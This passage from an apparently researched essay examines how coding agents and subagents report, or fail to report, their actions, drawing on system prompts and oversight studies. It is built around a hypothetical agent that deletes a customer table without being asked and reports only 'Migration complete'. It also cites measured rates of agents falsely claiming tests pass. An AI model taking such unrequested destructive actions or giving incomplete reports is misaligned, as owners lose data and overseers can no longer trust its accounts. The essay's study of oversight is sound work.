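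OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the guide to slightly older models, has a sample prompt that asks the model to infer the user's background knowledge from their prompt and the context, and to write accordingly. This makes sense for explanations, since a database engineer and a shop owner need different words. The two instructions are compatible, because an agent can estimate how much the shop owner understands about databases while assuming that the owner has seen none of its work.

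OpenAI presents the GPT-6.2 prompts as responses to behaviour it has seen in these models, so they are some evidence that the mistake occurs. But the behaviour OpenAI describes is unexplained shorthand, the main fault Jiang and colleagues found, rather than the omission of whole events.

### Claude Code's changing display

Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its chat products, but the wording of Claude Code's instructions quoted here comes from third parties, and Anthropic may have changed it since. CodeDocs Vault's *Prompts and Guardrails (verbatim)* copies a line from the program's source: "All text you output outside of tool use is displayed to the user." The line doesn't specify what is hidden from the user. *System Rules*, a commentary on the same line, takes it to mean that the user can't see tool calls. A model might read it the same way, or it might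 assume that the user sees tool calls too.

Other instructions specify more exactly what the user can see. Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts* (2026) lists and briefly describes the prompts extracted from the compiled code of a June 2026 version of Claude Code. In focus mode, the model gets a notice that the user sees only the final text, not the tool calls, their results or anything written between steps. In brief mode, even the model's ordinary text is hidden, so the model has to use a separate tool to send messages. An agent that runs background jobs has instructions to restate tool results.

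The same sentence can therefore reach the user in one mode and not in another. The conversation alone doesn't show the model which mode is active, but the software can supply that information.

### How a fact gets lost between a subagent and the user

When an agent delegates work to a subagent, a fact from that work reaches the user only if both agents report it. Anthropic's documentation page *Subagents in the SDK* explains that a subagent's tool calls and results stay inside the subagent. Only its final message goes back to the main agent, which may summarize it in its own reply. *Tools and system prompt of Claude Code* (calvinfo, 2025) reproduces an older instruction that told the main agent that the subagent's result "is not visible to the user" and that it should send the user a concise summary.

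This arrangement is partly meant to leave out detail. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends subagents for side tasks that would otherwise fill the main conversation with search results, logs and file contents. Leaving out detail becomes a problem when an important fact is omitted too.

Suppose the main agent asks a subagent to copy the old tables, and the subagent deletes "customers 2019". Information about the deletion, or why it matters, could be lost at any of these steps.

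| Step | What limits the information | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The main agent briefs the subagent | The subagent normally starts without the main conversation | The owner said the accountant needs the 2019 orders, but the subagent never hears this |
| The subagent reads the server's reply | An older version of Claude Code cut off output longer than 30,000 characters | The line about the deletion is in the part that is missing |
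| The subagent's context fills up | The software replaces earlier messages with a summary | The summary leaves out the deletion |
| The subagent reports to the main agent | Only its final message goes back | The subagent writes "All tables copied" |
| The main agent reports to the owner | It may summarize what the subagent wrote | The subagent mentioned the deletion, but the main agent leaves it out |
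| The owner reads the report | The owner may only skim it | The deletion is there, but the owner misses it |

If the subagent mentions the deletion in its final message, the main agent receives that information. Claude Code scans the message for text that imitates instructions and may add a warning or disable a tag, but Anthropic states that the scan never removes or rewords what the subagent wrote.

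However, the subagent has a reason to leave things out. In CodeDocs Vault's copy of the instructions, the general-purpose subagent is told to write a concise report because the caller, the main agent, will relay it to the user, "so it only needs the essentials". If the subagent doesn't mention the deletion, the main agent never learns of it and can't report it, whatever it thinks the owner knows. Researchers who find a deletion missing from a final report should therefore check the subagent's message before asking why the main agent left it out.

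Even a small loss at each step adds up. In a hypothetical case where subagents mentioned 90% of such deletions and main agents passed on 90% of those, owners would learn of 81%. Smyth and colleagues found that incomplete reviews were more often misleading when agents had to delegate.

Claude Code's instructions are much more careful about information going the other way, from the main agent to a subagent. CodeDocs Vault's copy tells the main agent to brief a new subagent like a clever colleague who has just walked into the room, because "it hasn't seen this conversation". The main agent should explain the purpose of the task and what it has already learned or ruled out, rather than assume the subagent knows. CodeDocs Vault's copy of the general-purpose subagent's instructions has no similar reminder that the main agent hasn't seen the subagent's work.

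Developers can add instructions about what a subagent must report. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* advises people to specify what a subagent should return, and the SDK documentation suggests instructing the main agent to preserve the subagent's output word for word if the user needs it. In a database migration, for example, a developer could require the subagent to list every table it changed or deleted, or write "none", and have the main agent pass this on unchanged. This covers only the kinds of change that someone thought to ask about. Preserving the subagent's exact words also doesn't help if the subagent never mentioned a deletion.

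### Pressure to keep reports short

The same prompts that instruct agents to relay details also instruct them to be brief. The GPT-5.3-Codex prompt calls for "very concise" answers by default. The GPT-5.1 prompt sets a default limit of ten lines, which the agent can exceed when the user needs more detail. A sample rule in OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.1 allows at most two sentences.

Claude Code's instructions for users outside Anthropic, in CodeDocs Vault's copy, ask the model to be "extra concise" and to concentrate on three things:

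- choices that the user has to make
- brief progress reports at major stages
- problems that force a change of plan

Deleting a table that the agent considers a duplicate doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. The agent has already made the decision, nothing went wrong, and the plan hasn't changed. An agent could follow these instructions and still report only "Migration complete."

Some of the instructions protect important facts. One of the Codex prompts in Diffchecker's comparison has the agent shorten a long answer by cutting file-by-file detail and recaps before it cuts the outcome, the checks it ran or any real risks. Under both prompts, the agent should tell the user if it couldn't do something, such as run tests. OpenAI also suggests that developers moving to GPT-6.2 reconsider instructions like "be concise", because its Astra model already writes more concisely than earlier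 ones.

A short report is therefore poor evidence that the agent assumed the user knew the rest, because the agent may have been obeying a length limit. Researchers could remove the limit and see whether the agent then reports the deletion, but this wouldn't settle the question. With more room, the agent might report everything it did, whatever it thinks the user knows.

In its GPT-5.3-Codex guide, OpenAI also advises developers to remove any prompting for an upfront plan or status updates, because such prompting can make the model stop abruptly before the work is finished. Without updates, the final report is the owner's main chance to learn about the deletion from the agent.

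A later passage in the same guide partly reverses this advice. From GPT-5.3-Codex on, developers can ask for updates, which OpenAI describes as one or two sentences at least every six steps or ten tool calls. A new label marks each message as commentary or the final answer, which helps keep the model from stopping early. The conflict between finishing the job and keeping the user informed therefore seems to be at least partly a technical problem that OpenAI has found ways to reduce. More updates also give the agent more chances to think it has already told the user something, which makes the GPT-6.2 instruction about the final answer more important.

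### Asking before acting

An agent that asks the owner before deleting a table also informs them about the deletion, so if the owner answers "yes, delete it", the agent can safely assume that they know. According to CodeDocs Vault's copy of Claude Code's instructions, the agent should check with the user before hard-to-reverse actions, such as dropping a database table.

But users can ask Claude Code to work more autonomously, and it may then act without confirmation. OpenAI's sample prompts for GPT-6.2 have the agent stop before destructive actions but let it make reasonable, reversible assumptions as long as it states them. An agent that knows the old server keeps backups for a week might consider the deletion reversible and go ahead. The owner would then depend on the agent to state that assumption.

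In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco quotes a line from Claude Code's instructions that tells the agent the user "is not watching in real time" and can't answer questions during the task. Milco got this text from the agent itself, so it is less reliable than a copy taken from the software. The line is there to stop the agent from holding up the work with questions, and Milco complains that the agent kept going off in directions nobody had approved. But a user who isn't watching also won't have seen what the agent did, which is a good reason for it to report more.

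A sample prompt in the GPT-6 guide could have a similar unintended effect. It includes an instruction not to add unsolicited warnings or disclaimers about hypothetical risks. An agent that applies this rule loosely might treat "I deleted a table, so check that you don't need it" as an unnecessary warning, even though the deletion has already happened.

Both companies have also published general principles for their models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) says the model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. It recommends limiting the harm from mistakes in carrying out a task by controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty, staying within bounds and giving users information. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes agents as filling in unspecified details themselves while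 carefully controlling their effects on the world.

Clarifying questions help when the agent is unsure what the owner wants. But even an agent that correctly believes the owner wants duplicates removed can wrongly assume the owner knows it has removed one.

*Claude’s Constitution* (January 2026) sets out the character and values that Anthropic wants Claude to have, including being exceptionally helpful while being honest and avoiding deceptive actions. Anthropic's summary, *Claude’s new constitution*, places honesty under being "broadly ethical" and describes being "broadly safe" as not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI. An agent that hides a deletion from its owner violates these principles, but one that sincerely thinks the owner saw the deletion isn't trying to deceive anyone, so a commitment to honesty may not change what it writes.

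An agent that assumes the user already knows what it did needs a rule for cases of doubt, such as "If you aren't sure the owner knows, say it." Honesty and control of side effects don't provide that rule. OpenAI's instruction to treat the final answer as the user's first look comes closer because it applies even when the agent is sure the user knows, but the agent must still decide which facts are important enough to report.

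### What the developers have measured

CodeDocs Vault's copy of Claude Code includes an instruction to "report outcomes faithfully". The agent must not claim that all tests pass when some have failed, must disclose any check it skipped, and must not hedge confirmed results. The copy marks the instruction as internal to Anthropic. By June 2026, Piebald's list included a prompt on truthful reporting, but the prompt's short description doesn't specify which users receive it.

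A programmer's comment next to the instruction lists a false-claim rate of 29–30% for one version of a model and 16.7% for another. These rates suggest why Anthropic added the instruction, but they don't measure its effect, which would require testing the same model with and without it. The rates also concern false claims, and an agent can fail to report a deletion without making a false claim.

According to another comment in the same copy, numerical word limits shortened the model's output by about 1.2% compared with asking it to be concise. Anthropic was using these limits only internally, to measure their effect on quality before any wider use. The comment doesn't mention what information, if any, the shorter answers left out.

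OpenAI says it refined the sample Codex prompt using internal tests of correctness, completeness and other qualities, but gives no results for individual lines. Nobody seems to have published measurements of whether any of these instructions makes agents report more of what the user hasn't seen. The nearest evidence is Jiang and colleagues' experiment, in which a notice about what the user had seen helped little without a list of required contents. If coding agents respond in the same way, the instruction to relay important details probably matters more than the statement that the user can't see command output.

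Researchers could use OpenAI's missing verb to test this. They could give one group of agents the corrected sentence about what the user sees, a second group the garbled sentence, and a third group neither. All three groups would also get an order to report important results. If agents with the corrected sentence mention more deletions than those with only the order, they are probably using the information about what the user sees. If all three groups do equally well, the order alone is probably enough. Outside researchers could run this test because the Codex software is open source and they can edit its prompts.

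## Records and displays that do not depend on the agent's judgment

Even an agent with good instructions has to decide what to put in its report. Developers can also have the software show the user some of the logged tool calls directly, whatever the agent believes the user knows. How much this helps depends on which calls the software shows and whether anyone reads them.

### What a user needs to know, and when

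*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) treats working with an agent as a case of grounding, Clark and Brennan's term for establishing mutual understanding. Before a task, the user needs to know what the agent can do and what it is about to do. During the task, they need to know what it is doing, and afterwards, whether it achieved the goal and what else it changed.

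"Migration complete" covers only the goal. The deleted table falls under what else the agent changed, which Bansal and colleagues treat as a separate question. In one of their examples, an agent booking a flight also signs the user up for a new credit card to get a better deal. A report on the booking might not mention the card. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents summarize any significant changes they have made, particularly irreversible ones.

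Choosing the right level of detail is harder. In another of their examples, an agent clearing space on a server deletes old files without asking, and some turn out to be critical project documents. But in a third, an agent running someone's social media accounts sends updates all day, and the user overlooks the important one, about a post the agent has moved to the date of a sensitive industry event. The move causes a backlash.

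Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents say little about steps the user expects and point out the surprising ones. This is sensible, but the original problem remains because the agent has to estimate what the user expects. An agent that wrongly thinks the owner of the mail-order firm knows about the duplicate table won't expect the owner to be surprised when it deletes the table.

### An action log beside the report

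The simplest design displays the log next to the report, as in Magentic-UI, a research agent from Microsoft that can use a web browser, run code and work with files. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes its display. One panel lists the steps of the plan, the actions the agent took under each step, and the final answer. The other shows the browser live and keeps screenshots, which users can open by clicking an icon beside the matching action. Users can also collapse a step to a summary of its actions.

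The owner could have found the deletion with this display, but only by opening the right step and recognising what the line meant. If the owner had collapsed the steps, they would have depended on a summary again.

Most steps in a log are also unnecessary for checking an answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) reviewed 96 web agent logs and marked the steps a person would need to verify the result. The average log had 12.26 steps, of which only 3.09 (25%) were needed. The rest included loading home pages, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

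The HANSEL system uses a language model to pick out the web pages that an agent's answer relied on. It then reopens them with the agent's searches and filters still in place, so the user can check them or correct a mistake. HANSEL found 86.3% of the pages the researchers had marked as evidence, and 80.2% of the pages it picked were correct. In a study with 14 people, it reduced the time and effort needed for correctly completed tasks.

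But a filter like this might well remove the deletion. HANSEL keeps what the agent needed to reach its answer, and an agent can copy a database without deleting anything. The owner needs a filter that keeps every step that changed something, whether or not the answer relied on it.

The log also has to be accurate. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study read in Magentic-UI's log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, and believed it, but the browser showed that the agent had added two. The display includes text describing what the agent did, and that text can be wrong in the same way as a final report. A record is also not independent of the agent if the agent can edit it.

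### Required fields

Developers could require every report to include an entry for anything the agent deleted or overwrote and another for anything it did that the user hadn't requested, much like the required fields in I-PASS. No agent system seems to require this yet.

The closest example is an experimental display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built for Magentic-UI. It lists the task's requirements, marks whether the agent met each one, and then lists the assumptions the agent made. In a database migration, one entry might be "Assumed that customers 2019 duplicates the main table." Participants liked seeing the assumptions, and some used them to find errors. However, the researchers prepared the entries by hand, so their study doesn't show how reliably an agent would fill them in.

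The owner would have learned of the deletion from a required field if the agent had filled it in truthfully. Better still, the software could fill in the field for deletions itself, because a command that deletes a table is easy to recognise in a log. Unrequested actions would be much harder to identify automatically. Someone who asks an agent to move a database may or may not want duplicates removed along the way, and a program can't tell which from the command alone.

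### Links from claims to tool calls

A third design links each claim in a report to the evidence for it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that does this for OpenAI's Codex. The system runs alongside the agent and doesn't rely on the agent to describe its own work. It first saves the messages, tool calls and results, and a program with fixed rules sorts them into records. A second language model then groups the records into pieces of work, such as inspecting files or running tests, and adds labelled links between them. A link might show that a command produced a file or that a test result supports a claim. The user can follow the links from a claim back to the original output.

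In one demonstration, an agent added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The first version passed the tests. The agent then checked how similar functions handle missing points in the network, added a safeguard and tested again. Its final message mentioned one passing test run, but LEDGER's display showed which run had tested which part of the function.

Kim and colleagues warn that the second model's groupings and links can be incomplete or wrong, so the display keeps the original records available. They demonstrated LEDGER on two sessions and didn't test whether it helps readers find errors.

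The owner would probably start from the claim "Migration complete" and reach the commands that copied the tables and the check that the new server responds. The deletion supports neither of these, so the links might never lead to it. FaithDetector has the same limitation because it also starts from claims. The owner could still find the deletion by browsing the display, but would need a reason to look.

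Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich argue that a display should also link each claimed outcome to the action that verified it, and mark any outcome that nothing in the log verifies. In their sample, 32.0% of claims described an outcome, such as "the bug is fixed", rather than an action. "Migration complete" is also a claim about an outcome. The agent checked that the new server responds but never compared the tables on the two servers, so a strict display would mark the claim as unverified. An owner who then compared the tables would find that one was missing.

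### Notices at the moment of action

When the agent proposes an irreversible action, Magentic-UI also pauses it until the user accepts or refuses. If the software had treated deleting a table as irreversible, the owner would have learned of the deletion before it happened.

But the software might count the deletion as reversible because of the backups. A rule that covers every table deletion avoids this. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) cites a system called SABER that similarly separates actions that change something from less consequential steps. The paper also argues that a human can't exercise meaningful control if they get the wrong evidence or arrive after the important change has happened.

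Notices that don't pause the agent work only if the user is watching, and users often aren't. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) rarely monitored their agents in real time. They mostly gave agents small tasks, so there may have been little to watch. But participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study also wanted to do other work while the agent ran. In one task, the agent looked up prices at the Seattle Aquarium and assumed that the user didn't live in Washington State. Only two of the twelve participants noticed, one whom Magentic-UI had asked about it and one who happened to be looking at the right moment.

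Requests for approval have problems too. Four participants wanted to suggest an alternative instead of just accepting or refusing. For example, an owner might want the agent to rename the old table and keep it. People may also approve requests without examining them. Some of the 12 regular AI users interviewed in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) described approving commands this way.

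### Steps that no plan mentioned

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also propose comparing the log with the agent's plan. The display would show which planned steps the agent carried out and which of its actions were not in the plan. If the owner had approved a plan to copy the tables, test the server and update the documentation, both sides could treat those steps as common ground. The deletion wasn't in the plan, so the owner would see it listed separately.

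Developers may need this comparison because many rely on the plan when they review an agent's work. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. One developer looked at the plan and the result and said, "I don't care what it does in between." But in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sample, agents left an average of 27.7% of their planned steps undone.

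A raw list of unplanned actions would be far too long. By the paper's measure, 87% of agents' actions appeared in no stated plan, or about 50 of the 59 in a typical session. The paper cautions that this doesn't mean agents mostly improvise, since the median plan had only six steps and a single step like "copy the tables" can take many commands.

A useful display would therefore need to distinguish those commands, which belong to the planned step, from the deletion, which doesn't. The study's method is too coarse for this because it counts copying a table and deleting one as the same type of action, so the software could match the deletion to the planned copying. The display would also need a way to determine which plan to use, since agents often wrote both a task list and a prose plan, and the two had little in common. Nobody seems to have built such a display yet, but it would be much shorter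 if it listed only unplanned actions that changed or deleted something.

### What readers notice

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people check Magentic-UI's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used the ordinary display. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the aquarium, and ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer.

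In the second study, participants judged answers from finished tasks with the help of three experimental summaries.

| Summary | Correct judgments of wrong answers | Correct judgments of right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Text with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

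Each summary came with different questions, only two of which had wrong answers, so the questions may explain some of the differences. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, which points to a problem with lists of steps. A step such as "Remove duplicate table" would look reasonable too, and the owner might not check whether the table really was a duplicate.

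For the third study, the researchers added the requirements and assumptions to Magentic-UI's log and linked each to the relevant text and screenshots. Participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half in each set were wrong.

| Measure | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
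| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people had rejected with the ordinary display. So the new display didn't help people catch more errors, but it made them more confident about the errors they missed. Because the study had only 12 participants, it can't rule out a large improvement in accuracy, and the increase in misplaced confidence is only just distinguishable from chance.

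The new display may have raised confidence partly because it repeated the agent's mistakes. If the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick beside that requirement. A display can look like an independent check even when it relies on the agent's account of its own work.

These studies tested whether people can spot a wrong answer, which isn't the same as noticing an unreported action. A line reading "Deleted customers 2019" may be easier to notice than a wrong ticket price because it states the fact outright. But the owner still has to read it, and attention may fade before the final report arrives. Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, watched four software engineers use a coding agent. All four paid close attention while planning. Two looked away from the screen while the agent worked, and afterwards none could correctly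 recall how many functions its program contained. The study was very small and covered a single task, and few people would bother to remember the number of functions.

Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

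In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required tests to check the code, but often this was only a general check, such as asking the agent to look over its own work. In five cases, participants produced output that exposed the defect and still didn't recognise it. The owner could likewise read that the agent had deleted a table and not realise that the table held the only copy of some orders. A good notice would therefore include how many rows the table had and when the backup expires.

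Attention can also recover. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results. They fixed 12 of 24 right after a task that visibly failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when a successful task came in between. The last figure comes from only six people, so the effect may not hold up. If it does, a general warning to check carefully will soon wear off, and a notice attached to the deletion itself should work better.

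### Reporting by type of action

One objection to all these designs is that showing people everything makes it harder to find what matters, and the evidence supports it. Only a quarter of the steps in the web agents' logs were needed to check the answer, and one of the engineers Catalan and colleagues watched responded to the agent's output with the words in the title of their paper.

The software can also choose what to report by type of action, instead of reporting everything or relying on the agent's guess about what the user knows. It would report every deletion, payment or message to an outsider, even when the agent is sure the user already knows, and would never report reading a file. In STEAM's cost rule, this amounts to setting the chance that the user doesn't know to 100% for the actions that are always reported, so a mistaken estimate can't keep the agent silent.

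Such a list could be short. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found about one irreversible command for every five sessions. They searched for only a few kinds of command, but five times as many would still be only about one line per session. Some lines would be about deletions that users had asked for, and reading those would take a few seconds.

However, an action's type is only a rough guide to its importance. Deleting a temporary file and deleting years of customer orders are both deletions. If an agent deletes hundreds of temporary files, the user could miss the one line about the customer table unless the software groups the files together or lists databases separately. A list of types also misses harm that depends on circumstances. Rescheduling a social media post is routine, and it went wrong in Bansal and colleagues' example only because of what else was happening on the new date. The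 software can guarantee that the user hears about certain kinds of action, but the agent still has to recognise when an ordinary one matters.
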